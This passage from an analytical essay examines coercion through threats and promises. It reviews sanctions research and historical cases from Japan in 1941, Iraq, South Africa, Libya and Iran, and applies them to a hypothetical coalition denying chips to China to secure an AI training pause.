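The first row matches the 36% that Pauly cites for stronger states, which the publisher's summary of Pauly's book rounds to a third. The first two rows show the opposite of what we would expect if threats succeeded mainly because targets feared the challenger's strength. Doubts about a strong state's promises could explain this pattern, but so could strong states' tendency to demand too much. Sechser presents these comparisons as preliminary because they do not control for other differences between the episodes.

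The figures on displays of force support the older view that coercion depends on believable threats. Challengers that moved troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres succeeded four times as often as those that did not. States probably make such displays mostly in the disputes they care about most, so the manoeuvres may not explain the whole difference. Post and Sechser, in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, describe a disagreement about why such displays might work. One explanation is that a leader who mobilises publicly has more to lose by backing down. Another is that mobilisation puts the challenger in a better position to fight.

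Stronger signals may not help every coercer. Cebul and colleagues describe Max Abrahms's (2013) argument that terrorists make their promises less credible by escalating, because extreme violence convinces governments that the terrorists' aims are also extreme. Governments then doubt that concessions would bring peace.

American threats have an especially poor reputation. Art and Cronin (2003) examined 15 prominent cases of American coercive diplomacy and, according to Cebul and colleagues, found no complete successes and more failures than qualified successes. In *Assumption #2*, Borghard (2021) reviewed American threats since the Cold War, including those against Serbia over Kosovo in 1999, the Taliban in 2001 and Iraq in 2002. In nearly every case the target refused and the United States used force.

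Lists like these can make coercion look less effective than it is, because threats that succeed quietly are easier to forget than threats that lead to war. Borghard's review concentrates on major military interventions, most of which would not have happened if the preceding threat had worked. Sechser's dataset is meant to include every threat that meets its definition, and it records a successful American threat against Haiti in the 1990s. Borghard includes Haiti in a list of interventions but does not examine it in detail.

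Judging whether coercion succeeded can also be difficult. In late 1972 the United States bombed Hanoi and Haiphong to make North Vietnam accept its ceasefire terms, and North Vietnam signed an agreement soon afterwards. Chamberlain counted this as a success. Sechser objected that North Vietnam had accepted almost the same terms three months earlier, and that it conquered South Vietnam two years after signing. In a sample of 15 or 20 cases, a few such judgements can change the conclusion.

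### Which coercers meet resistance

Sechser's later study of more than 200 threats, which first appeared in 2016, tested the promise more directly by examining whether targets resist when they have reason to expect more demands. According to Cebul and colleagues' summary, targets were more likely to resist a challenger that was close by, had attacked them before, or could project military power over long distances. Each of these makes it easier for the challenger to return with another demand, or more likely that it will.

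Some of these characteristics should also make the original threat more believable. For instance, a neighbour with a large army can plainly carry out an attack. If only the threat mattered, targets should have given in to such challengers more readily. They resisted more, which suggests that something else outweighed the threat, plausibly fear of further demands.

Sechser cautions that his data cannot prove this. The data record where the challenger was, what it had done before and how the target responded, but not whether the target believed the promise. Hatred or wounded pride, for example, might lead a country to resist a neighbour that had attacked it before, even if it fully expected the neighbour to be satisfied this time. The survey measured beliefs directly but did not involve real governments, so each study partly fills the other's gaps.

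A chip coalition would have several of the characteristics associated with resistance. It would include the United States, which can project power almost anywhere, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are all close to China. Japan also invaded China in the 1930s. But Sechser studied threats of force, and only 24 of the 210 episodes in his 2011 dataset involved more than one challenger, so the statistics provide little direct evidence about a coalition that withholds goods.

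### How often economic sanctions succeed

Economic sanctions are a closer parallel to chip denial, since both interrupt trade. In the best-known count, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott judged that sanctions had worked in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about a third, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. The third edition of their book, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, expanded the analysis to 174 cases.

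The political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of the 40 successes. He argued that the direct or indirect use of force had settled 18 of them, that the target never made the demanded concessions in eight, and that six were trade disputes. Counting only five successes in 115 cases lowers the success rate to about 4%. *International Security* published Pape's challenge in 1997 and later articles in the debate, including *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

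Much of the disagreement is about how much sanctions must achieve by themselves to count as a success. If a government gives in to a combination of sanctions and military pressure, Hufbauer and his co-authors may credit the sanctions with contributing, while Pape attributes the outcome to force. Pape's standard is more useful to a coalition that intends to rely on chip denial alone. A coalition prepared to combine denial with other pressure could reasonably use Hufbauer's more generous count, but it could not then assume that denial would have worked without that pressure.

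Neither count measures how much sanctions weaken a target that refuses to comply. According to IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, sanctions have a poor record of coercing governments but a better one of constraining what they can do.

### How sanctions end

Success rates also leave out how sanctions ended and what the states imposing them had said about ending them. Attia and Grauvogel (2023), in *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018*, collected this information from official documents for 399 cases of sanctions by the United States, the European Union, the United Nations and regional organisations. More than 73% of these cases had ended by 2018. The accompanying *International Sanctions Termination Dataset* lists sanctions by different senders against the same country as separate cases.

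Senders frequently lift sanctions without getting what they wanted. *Easier In Than Out* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2019) describes an earlier version of the data, with 292 cases, in which fewer than half of the sanctions ended with even partial compliance. *The Termination of International Sanctions*, from GIGA, the German research institute that hosts the project, puts the share ending in complete compliance at less than a third.

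A target has some reason to wait, because senders sometimes give up. *The termination of international sanctions* (Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest, 2020) compared sanctions that ended because the target complied with those that ended because the sender gave up. Targets were more likely to comply when their economies were weak and their politics unstable. Senders were more likely to give up after a change of leadership, or when they were politically aligned with the target. In 2009, for example, President Obama lifted sanctions on 44 countries that had refused to grant Americans immunity from the International Criminal Court, a demand made by the previous administration.

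Attia and Grauvogel found that sanctions ended sooner when the sender had clearly stated the requirements for ending them. They lasted significantly longer when the sender changed its goals or had invested in bodies to monitor them. The theory of assurances would predict the results on stated requirements and changing goals.

Sanctions can end quickly because the sender gives up, so shorter sanctions are not necessarily more successful. Oskar Hedman's thesis used the same dataset to examine whether 245 American sanctions regimes achieved their aims. Clear termination requirements made success more likely, especially for newly imposed sanctions. Expiry dates and oversight bodies had no clear effect, and provisions for regular review may have made success less likely. This is a student thesis, so it adds only modestly to the evidence.

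Clear requirements may not have caused these results. A precise condition is easier to write for a modest demand than for an ambitious one, and a sender that wants a settlement has more reason to write one. The African Union, for instance, suspends member states after coups until they restore constitutional government. Attia and Grauvogel report that its sanctions on Mauritania, Guinea and Niger each lasted no more than two years. The condition was clear, but the countries' own politicians could also accept it for domestic reasons. Joining a pause would be a far larger concession for China, however carefully the coalition wrote its exit terms.

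The finding about monitoring bodies also needs careful interpretation. These bodies, which include sanctions committees and panels of experts, oversee the sanctions themselves and are different from the inspectors who would check data centres under a pause. Senders may create monitoring bodies mainly for difficult disputes that were going to last anyway. But Attia and Grauvogel suggest that a sender that has invested heavily in these bodies may also become reluctant to lift sanctions that are not working.

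American practice would be a poor model for exit terms. In the 2019 data, more than a third of the documents imposing American sanctions stated no clear objective. About 10% of American decisions provided for a review and 5% set an expiry date. American sanctions also lasted longest, averaging eight years, against seven for the United Nations and six for the European Union. Clear terms do not guarantee a quick end, though, since United Nations sanctions lasted nearly as long and most of them had both review provisions and clear requirements for relief.

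Relief from one sender may not mean much if others continue their sanctions, and a chip coalition would run this risk if its members lifted their restrictions at different times. More than 50 of the 109 sanctioned countries in the 2019 data faced several senders at once, and the senders lifted their sanctions in the same year in less than a third of these cases. When the European Union eased its measures against Zimbabwe between 2010 and 2014, American sanctions remained, and a European diplomat told the researchers that Zimbabweans tended to confuse the two.

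### The threats missing from the counts

A target that believes both the threat and the promise may give in before the coercer imposes sanctions, so a count of imposed sanctions omits such cases. Attia and Grauvogel cite research by Daniel Drezner (2003), which found that governments sometimes change their behaviour when only threatened with sanctions, so some of the most successful sanctions never take effect.

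Suppose coercers threaten sanctions in 100 disputes. The target concedes immediately in 45 of them. The coercers impose sanctions in the other 55, and 18 of those targets eventually concede. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will report a success rate of 33% (18 of 55), even though coercion succeeded in 63 of the 100 disputes.

The same sorting continues after sanctions begin. Targets that are going to concede tend to do so early, which leaves the more stubborn ones. Sanctions that have lasted ten years may therefore be unlikely to succeed because the remaining targets are stubborn, not because sanctions become less effective over time.

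Data on military threats have a similar problem. Sechser's dataset includes threats that succeeded without force, but only if the challenger made an explicit demand. A weak state may give a powerful neighbour what it wants before the neighbour asks. If this happens often, strong states will mostly make explicit threats in difficult cases, and the 36% success rate of those threats will understate the states' influence.

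Other kinds of selection make coercion look more effective than it is. Governments often avoid making threats that they expect to fail, and those disputes do not appear in the data either. Nobody knows how many such disputes there are, so researchers cannot correct the published rates by adding the missing cases.

Selection also makes it harder to identify why coercion fails. Targets that end up sanctioned are disproportionately those that doubted the threat, doubted the promise or could not accept the demand, and a count of imposed sanctions does not separate these groups. Sechser's data also include threats from challengers that may have intended to attack whatever the target did, because their insincerity often became apparent only later. If a challenger did intend to attack regardless, its promise to refrain if the target complied was false, and the target was right to doubt it.

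These distinctions affect how the rates apply to chip denial. China has been under chip controls since 2022, so the stage when the threat of denial alone might have won an easy concession has passed. But the coalition would still be making a new demand, since the existing controls did not ask China to join a pause, and it could threaten to tighten them. With a country that can still buy advanced chips freely and has no plans to train large models, the coalition would be starting with a threat, so the success rates for imposed sanctions would probably understate its chance of success.

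## Historical cases: Japan, Iraq, South Africa and Libya

Officials in targeted countries sometimes argued in private about whether giving in would end the pressure, and kept notes or recordings. Archives of these records can show what a target believed, which statistics seldom do. The table compares four cases. Japan's is the closest precedent for chip denial because the United States cut off its oil, an essential input that Japan could not replace at home. The other three involve attempts to build nuclear weapons.

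| Case | What the coercers demanded | What would end the pressure | What the target's leaders believed | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Withdrawal from Indochina and later China, and an end to the alliance with Germany | Unclear in August, all of these by November | The United States would keep asking for more | Went to war |
| Iraq, 1991–1998 | Proof that it had given up its banned weapons | Disarmament under the UN resolution, but a new government according to American officials | Some early hope of relief, then none | Disarmed in secret, hid the evidence, then stopped cooperating |
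| South Africa, 1975–1989 | A treaty commitment not to have nuclear weapons, and an end to apartheid | Both together | Giving way on nuclear weapons alone would bring no relief | Built six bombs |
| Libya, 1998–2003 | Two bombing suspects, then its weapons programmes | UN relief for the first, American relief for the second | The offer might be a trap | Complied with each demand in turn |

### What archives can and cannot test

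Pauly studied Iraq, South Africa and Libya, along with Iran. He counts at least 21 cases in which states threatened sanctions or force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and he chose four in which the state making the threat and its target were not allies. His sources include South African government papers, recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, interviews with former officials, and the files of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. For each episode he rated how believable and severe the threat was and how believable the promise was, then looked at which of these had changed when the target gave in or refused.

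He also compared the reasons officials gave one another. If weak threats were the problem, officials who chose defiance should have called the threat a bluff or the pain bearable. If weak promises were the problem, they should have said that they would be punished even if they complied.

Pauly's nuclear cases may exaggerate how much promises matter, because a government that fears for its survival may care more about promises than one bargaining over trade. He told Edel-Hänni (2018), in *Reid Pauly*, that he picked nuclear programmes because promises should be hardest to believe there, so a theory that worked for them should also work elsewhere. He also knew how each episode ended when he rated it, which may have influenced his ratings.

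The cases also don't establish exactly how threats and promises are related. In his doctoral thesis, *Stop or I'll shoot, comply and I won't*, Pauly (2019) covered South Africa, Libya and Iran and proposed that threats and promises do not always strengthen or weaken together. In his later book, which draws on much the same history but adds Iraq, he argues that strengthening a threat undermines the promise.

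### Japan and the oil embargo

By 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years and had allied itself with Germany and Italy. It imported 90% of its oil, and 75–80% of those imports came from the United States, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009). The United States had been restricting other exports since 1940, first aviation fuel and scrap iron, then steel and copper. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied the south of French Indochina, from which they could attack British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets in the United States.

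Roosevelt did not mean to stop all oil sales. He described the freeze as a noose around Japan's neck that he would jerk now and then, and he feared that a complete cutoff would drive Japan to seize the Dutch oilfields. But Japanese buyers now needed an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to release their money. Officials who wanted a harder policy, among them Dean Acheson, refused every application. Roosevelt discovered this in August, after a conference with Churchill, and let the refusals stand. The record suggests he may have thought a reversal would look like a retreat. Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets too, and Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade.

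A chip coalition would also work through licences, and could have this problem in reverse. After its leaders agreed to relief, officials who opposed the deal could delay or block that relief by holding up or refusing licence applications.

Japan could not be sure what it had to do for the United States to resume oil sales. In *American reaction*, an interview with Laurence Rees, the historian Akira Iriye says that Washington said little about this in August. The implication was that Japan would have to leave at least southern Indochina, and he thinks China became an issue only later.

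In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to his book, Pauly draws on the political scientist Dale Copeland to describe the talks that followed. On 28 August Japan's ambassador, Kichisaburō Nomura, offered significant concessions, including a promise of non-aggression towards Japan's neighbours. Roosevelt added two more conditions on 3 September. Nomura offered further concessions the next day, and the United States rejected them. After another round of talks in November, the Americans presented ten demands. They wanted Japan to leave Indochina, China and its alliance with Germany. Japanese leaders feared that they would also have to give up Manchuria, which Japan had held since 1931.

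Meanwhile, Japan's position was weakening. Record puts its oil stocks at 18 to 24 months of normal consumption, though they would run out sooner if it went to war. On 6 September Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the national planning board, told a conference held before the emperor that the stocks would run out by the following June or July, even with strict controls on civilian use. Japan's planners also expected its fleet to fall from 70% of the American fleet's tonnage in late 1941 to 30% by 1944.

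A paper for the September conference warned that if Japan gave way, the United States "is sure to demand more and more concessions on our part". In November Japan's leaders decided to go to war in early December unless diplomacy succeeded. On 7 December Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, to keep it from interfering while Japanese forces seized Southeast Asia.

Historians disagree about whether clearer or more modest terms would have prevented the war. Pauly thinks Japan's leaders chose war because they had concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did. John Toland, whom Record quotes, argued that the United States could easily have achieved its two original aims, separating Japan from Hitler and stopping its advance southwards, if it had not also insisted on freeing China. In late 1941 Nomura proposed a smaller deal that would restore the position before July,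 with Japan out of southern Indochina and American oil flowing again. The heads of the American army and navy supported this because they wanted more time to prepare their defences.

Other evidence suggests that Japan would not have kept such a deal for long. On 2 July, before the embargo, its leaders approved the move into southern Indochina and accepted that it might lead to war with the United States. The historian Ian Kershaw argues that no faction of the Japanese elite could give up the goal of victory in China. Japan also wanted an empire partly to end its dependence on American supplies, and a deal that restored those supplies would have left it dependent again.

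Record thinks war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941, given Japan's ambitions. He also thinks the United States might have avoided it by accepting some Japanese dominance in Manchuria and northern China, which would have meant changing its demands rather than explaining them better. *From Dialogue to War*, on the history blog Friar Musings, reports that most historians now reject the older view that the November demands made war inevitable by themselves, because it neglects the Japanese military's control over policy.

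In the earlier calculation's terms, Pauly blames a high *q*, the chance of being punished after complying, while Record blames a high *c*, the loss from complying. Clear terms can lower *q* but not *c*, so they would have been most likely to work in August, when the United States might have demanded only that Japan leave southern Indochina. By late November the Americans had made their demands clear, and Japan's leaders considered accepting them worse than war.

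The threat was also vague. In August Churchill's government proposed that Britain and the United States both warn Japan that further expansion could mean war, but Roosevelt would not go that far. But a clearer warning might not have changed much, because Japan's leaders already assumed the United States would fight if they attacked the British and Dutch colonies.

Chip denial is less likely than an oil embargo to provoke a desperate attack. Oil is gone once an army burns it, but chips work for years, so a state cut off from new ones has no fixed date when its computers will stop. Japan could also hope to replace American oil by conquest. The nearest equivalent today would be seizing TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but these would still need foreign machines, parts and materials. Japan's declining naval strength relative to the United States is a closer parallel to chip denial. A government that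 expects to grow weaker every year has a reason to act early, even if it has enough chips for now.

### Iraq and the moving goal

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and kept them in place after an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out. Resolution 687, passed in April 1991, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council would consider lifting sanctions once inspectors had verified this. The sanctions put severe pressure on Iraq, which had imported 70% of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals before the war.

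The terms for ending sanctions on Iraq specified what it had to do, who would judge its compliance and what it would get in return, but members of the UN Security Council disagreed about what those terms meant. France and Russia wanted to lift sanctions gradually as Iraq complied, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first.

Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, along with the records that could have proved it, according to a 2004 CIA review and recordings of Saddam's meetings with his advisers that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who oversaw the programmes, wanted Iraq to declare only what the inspectors already knew. Iraqi leaders expected a short inspection followed by sanctions relief. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up everything and received "not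 even a piece of bread". The inspectors kept finding things that Iraq had not declared, so they had good reason to think he was still cheating.

Iraq tried several ways to get the sanctions lifted. In November 1993 it accepted long-term monitoring, which it had resisted for two years, and got no relief. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait, hoping to trade their withdrawal for an end to sanctions, but the United States kept the Security Council united and he backed down. Early in 1995 Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, told him that once the technical and legal excuses were gone, the Americans would still refuse relief for political reasons.

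Kamil defected to Jordan that August and told inspectors and American intelligence officers what he knew. Iraq then led the inspectors to boxes of documents at his chicken farm. The CIA later judged this a genuine attempt at disclosure, but at the time it strengthened the belief that Iraq was a skilled deceiver with more to hide. This was one of the forms of the assurance dilemma that Pauly describes, in which a concession reveals enough to make the coercer more suspicious.

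In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said openly what Aziz had predicted. She called for a change of government in Iraq and rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. He stopped cooperating with the inspectors in August 1998. In October the United States made his overthrow its official policy, and in December American and British aircraft bombed Iraq. Aziz later explained that sanctions were enough to bear, and that having inspectors as well "had been too much".

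Aziz had a political interest in blaming the United States, so his public explanation proves little by itself. His private advice in 1995 is better evidence, because he gave it while Iraq was still seeking a way out of sanctions. But Saddam's advisers feared him, and some may have told him what he wanted to hear. Rolf Ekéus, who led the UN inspectors until 1997, later gave a similar account, saying that inspections could work only if Iraq could earn sanctions relief, and that granting it would have been too politically damaging for American leaders.

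Some critics think sanctions failed because they were too weak. Saddam and his circle passed the suffering on to ordinary Iraqis, and he doubted that the United States would accept the casualties of a ground war. Others think he wanted Iran and Israel to believe he still had the weapons, though Pauly found no new support for this in the documents. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, emphasises confusion inside the government, where officials feared that Saddam would punish them for disclosing too much, even when they had permission. Both sides' fears could have played a part at the same time.

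After 1998, the size of the demand is probably the best explanation, as Pauly accepts. The United States may not even have been bargaining by then. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser during the Gulf War, said in 2003 that sanctions had worked because they kept Saddam from rebuilding his army.

Pauly counts the last episode as a test that his theory fails. In November 2002, facing an American military build-up and with almost no promise of safety, Saddam let the inspectors back in. Pauly notes, however, that Iraq no longer had any weapons programme to give up. The concession did not save Saddam, and President Bush said privately in March 2003 that American troops would go in even if Saddam left the country.

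### South Africa and two demands with one punishment

From 1975 the United States pressed South Africa to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which would have required it to forgo nuclear weapons and open all its nuclear facilities to the IAEA. Washington stopped supplying fuel for a research reactor and refused to refund what South Africa had already paid. Over the same years, foreign governments increasingly pressed South Africa to end apartheid.

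Pauly argues in his chapter on South Africa, *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, that the government refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it expected sanctions over apartheid to continue either way. In 1977 Soviet satellites found a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and South Africa called off a test there under American and French pressure. Andre Buys, who later led a working group on nuclear strategy, saw two options, to end the programme or to build the weapons, and said, "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

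President Reagan tried to treat apartheid and nuclear trade as separate issues, but in 1986 Congress overrode his veto and passed sanctions that covered both. That year an American envoy told South Africa's foreign minister that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform. South Africa's leaders had already reviewed the nuclear programme in September 1985, while sanctions were hurting the economy, and decided to keep it.

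South Africa's leaders had other reasons to want the bomb. Cuban troops with Soviet support were fighting in Angola, and South Africa had no powerful ally to protect it. It planned to reveal or test a weapon in a crisis to force the United States to intervene on its side. Even a fully believable offer of sanctions relief might not have outweighed these security concerns.

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and decided to end apartheid and dismantle the bombs. Pauly's main explanation for the disarmament is that white leaders did not want to hand nuclear weapons to a Black-majority government. Cuban troops were also leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and de Klerk had moral objections to the weapons. Pauly does not credit a better American promise. De Klerk did want sanctions lifted, but he thought South Africa would have to satisfy both demands first. The case is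 therefore better evidence about why South Africa refused for so long than about why it eventually disarmed.

The United States published its conditions for lifting the sanctions in its 1986 law, and granted relief within weeks of South Africa meeting them. The law listed five conditions, all concerning apartheid, including the release of political prisoners, the repeal of two segregation laws and the start of negotiations on democratic government. When de Klerk visited Washington in September 1990, South Africa had not fully met three of them, and President George H. W. Bush kept the sanctions in place. South Africa met the rest by June 1991 and joined the NPT in July, and Bush lifted the law's sanctions on 10 July.

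Sanctions relief came long before anyone could be certain that South Africa had disarmed. De Klerk's government dismantled the bombs in secret and did not admit until March 1993 that they had existed, partly because it feared that inspectors would treat the country like Iraq. The IAEA confirmed the dismantlement in 1994, but it needed until 2010 to establish that no significant quantity of nuclear material was missing, because inspectors had to measure the uranium in every waste drum. If the United States had waited for that finding, relief would have come 19 years later than it did. A chip coalition would likewise have to choose how much doubt about undeclared chips to accept before it resumed supplies.

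### Libya and the promise that expired

The United States and Britain persuaded Libya to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003. They delivered the relief they had promised, but in 2011 they helped to overthrow its leader, Muammar Qaddafi.

The United States and Britain began by separating the Lockerbie bombing from the dispute over Libya's weapons programmes. Libyan agents had planted a bomb that destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, and the UN had imposed sanctions in response. In 1998 the two governments offered to lift the UN sanctions if Libya handed over two suspects, while American sanctions would stay until Libya gave up its weapons programmes. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the Security Council suspended its sanctions. Qaddafi had therefore seen his opponents keep a smaller promise before he had to make the larger concession.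 Washington had also dropped its demand for his removal, which Pauly considers the main obstacle before 1998.

In early 2003 Qaddafi's son Seif contacted British intelligence about Libya's weapons, and talks began in March. The Libyans asked for non-aggression pacts and other security guarantees, but the Americans and British replied that Libya would have to disarm first. Qaddafi still feared that if he admitted to having a weapons programme, they would use the admission to justify an invasion, as they were doing with Iraq.

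The order of events over the next few months matters for explaining why he gave in:

- In October, American and British agents intercepted a ship carrying parts for Libyan uranium centrifuges. They told Libya privately instead of announcing it, and Libya let a secret inspection team in within two weeks.
- In November, they gave the Libyans a recording of a Libyan official discussing centrifuges with A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear technology. They also delivered a personal message from President George W. Bush.
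- In early December, Libya admitted that it had wanted nuclear weapons and surrendered its warhead designs.
- In mid-December, American troops captured Saddam, and Qaddafi hesitated again. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, telephoned him and promised a positive response if he was explicit about disarming. Libya announced its decision on 19 December.

Pauly argues that the private handling of the intelligence reassured Qaddafi by showing him that his opponents already knew what he was hiding and had not used it against him. His son later said much the same. A simpler explanation is that the agents had caught Libya and denial had become pointless. Iraq's disclosures after Kamil's defection also fit this explanation. It does not explain why Qaddafi hesitated after Saddam's capture, though, since by then Qaddafi had little left to hide.

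Vice President Dick Cheney credited the Iraq war with Libya's decision to disarm, stressing that Libya announced it five days after American troops captured Saddam. Libya had made its most important admissions before the capture, so the timing does not show that the capture prompted the decision. But Seif Qaddafi made his approach as the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, and Pauly accepts that the invasion made Muammar Qaddafi more willing to take a risk. Sanctions had also left Libya's oil industry short of investment, with output at half its 1970s peak. The nuclear programme was struggling for lack of expertise, so Libya may have given up less than it appeared to.

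The records cannot show how much each of these mattered. Nobody knows what happened to Libya's government archives after the 2011 civil war, so Pauly had to rely mainly on accounts from American and British participants and on interviews with Libyan officials. These are weaker evidence than the recordings from Iraq.

Khan's equipment had left Libya by September 2004, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions within a year and a half of the announcement. It restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006 and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism soon afterwards. Bush and Blair wanted other governments to see that Libya had benefited from disarming. The United States never gave Libya a formal security guarantee, but in June 2006 Britain and Libya promised in a joint letter not to use force against each other.

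In 2011 Qaddafi's forces were fighting an uprising, and Western leaders feared a massacre. The United States, Britain and other NATO members intervened, and Qaddafi was overthrown and killed. The promise in the 2003 bargain failed because the new crisis made it seem unimportant to people who had not made it. According to Pauly, the memoirs of President Obama and his advisers suggest that the bargain played almost no part in their decision to intervene. A few younger staff members warned that countries such as Iran might conclude that they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion moved on.

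In March 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a way to leave the country defenceless before an attack. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, complained that the United States habitually backed out of commitments. But Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and Pauly told Edel-Hänni that reputation may therefore matter less than Washington thinks.

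## The 2015 Iran nuclear deal and the American withdrawal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions in return. In May 2018 the United States left the deal and reimposed its sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran had kept to its limits. Unlike Japan in 1941, Iran knew in detail what it had to do and what it would get. It still lost most of the relief, because a new American president was able to reverse his predecessor's commitment.

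### How the pressure built up

The dispute was mainly about enrichment. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for power stations typically contains less than 5% uranium-235 and weapons about 90%, but the same machines can make both. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit* (2018), enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to make weapons-grade material. Iran was enriching uranium to 20% by the early 2010s.

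European governments negotiated with Iran from 2003 to 2005 without the United States, and the talks failed. President George W. Bush insisted that Iran enrich no uranium. The United States joined a new round in 2006, but Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice ruled out security assurances. In 2009, President Obama offered talks without preconditions and held back new sanctions, but Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, did not take up the offer. Sanctions were still bearable then, and Pauly reports that Iran's annual growth had fallen only from 5.7% to 4.1%.

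The pressure rose sharply from 2010:

- In June 2010 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1929, which linked Iran's oil income to its nuclear work and so gave the European Union grounds for an oil embargo.
- American laws threatened to shut foreign banks out of the United States if they dealt with Iran's central bank.
- In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments.
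- An American law of August 2012 locked Iran's oil revenue in escrow accounts, and another, in January 2013, targeted shipping and its insurance.

Many of the American measures were secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for trading with the target. A German bank that handled an Iranian payment, for example, might break no German law but could lose its access to dollars.

Iran's crude oil exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013. Its economy shrank by 9% from 2012 to 2014, the rial lost 56% of its value, and inflation reached 40%. Mismanagement contributed, but analysts estimated in 2015 that the economy was 10–15% smaller than it would have been without sanctions. The United States also deployed a bomb that could reach Fordow, an enrichment plant Iran had built inside a mountain.

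### The interim agreement

American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman in the summer of 2012. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on getting sanctions lifted. In August the Americans offered to consider allowing very limited enrichment under close inspection. The two sides and the other powers announced an interim agreement, the Joint Plan of Action, on 24 November 2013.

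Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5%, to dilute half of its 20% uranium and turn the rest into reactor fuel, and to install no more centrifuges. In return, it could bring home $700 million a month of its oil revenue and resume trade in petrochemicals, gold and car parts. Its oil exports were held at about 1.1 million barrels a day. The most damaging sanctions therefore remained while negotiators worked on a final deal, and each side had two years to see the other keep a smaller promise.

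The wording on enrichment left room for disagreement. In the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*, the parties anticipate a "mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits". Iran could present this as acceptance of its right to enrich, but the Obama administration denied that it had recognised that right.

### Why Iran agreed

Economic pain is the simplest explanation for why Iran negotiated. Iran ignored Obama's offer when sanctions were mild and negotiated when they were severe, and Rouhani told voters that the country's problems came from its handling of the nuclear issue. Pauly accepts that the pain was necessary but argues that it worked only because the United States also convinced Iran that a deal would end it. He identifies three ways American officials did this.

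The negotiators separated the nuclear dispute from the others. Over three decades the United States had imposed sanctions on Iran over terrorism, missiles and human rights as well as nuclear work, often on the same banks and companies. Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator, called the result a "very tangled mess". The official American reason for cutting off Iran's central bank was money laundering, but Gary Samore, a former White House official, admitted that the real reason was Iran's nuclear work. The negotiators agreed to restore the bank's access to SWIFT and unfreeze its foreign assets, but to leave the money-laundering label in place.

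The Obama administration also tried to restrain others who might punish Iran after a deal. Congress could have passed new sanctions, so the White House negotiated the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which gave Congress a limited time to reject the agreement. Opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a presidential veto. To keep Israel from attacking, the administration withheld the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs Israel would have needed, and shared American plans for a strike with it.

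Finally, the powers did not require Iran to admit to its past weapons research. American intelligence already knew a good deal about that research, so the powers let the IAEA publish its findings and end its inquiry.

The first of these is the best supported. Iranian negotiators wanted annexes naming each sanction and company, and the last issue they settled was the wording of the UN resolution that would lift some measures and keep others. Governments do not usually bargain that hard over promises they consider irrelevant. The argument about Israel is weaker. Colin Kahl, an adviser to Vice President Biden, told Pauly that the Iranians assumed Israel would attack only with American permission. If they had always assumed this, they would have learned little about American control from seeing the United States restrain Israel.

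Congress passed the law on congressional review in May 2015, a year and a half after the interim agreement. The law may have helped to conclude the deal, but it cannot have brought Iran into negotiations.

Perhaps the American concession on enrichment mattered more. Pauly doubts this, because the powers had hinted since 2006 that Iran might eventually keep some enrichment, and Iran had not changed its position. But the 2006 offer required Iran to suspend enrichment before talks began, whereas the interim agreement let it keep enriching up to 5% during them. An Iranian leader who could not be seen to stop enrichment might well have accepted the later offer after rejecting the earlier one.

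Pauly's evidence about 2015 comes largely from American officials, who have reason to credit their own diplomacy, and there are no Iranian records comparable to Saddam's tapes. Khamenei did not sound reassured in April 2015, when he warned his negotiators that once the other side had what it wanted, "they will laugh at you". In terms of the earlier calculation, sanctions had raised *h*, the harm of refusing, and the enrichment offer had lowered *c*, what Iran would lose by complying. So Iran may have needed only a modest reduction in *q*, its estimate of the chance that it would be punished anyway.

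### What Iran accepted

The final deal, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (JCPOA, 2015), was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the talks, Iran had been two or three months away. The table lists the main limits, most of which ran from 16 January 2016.

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
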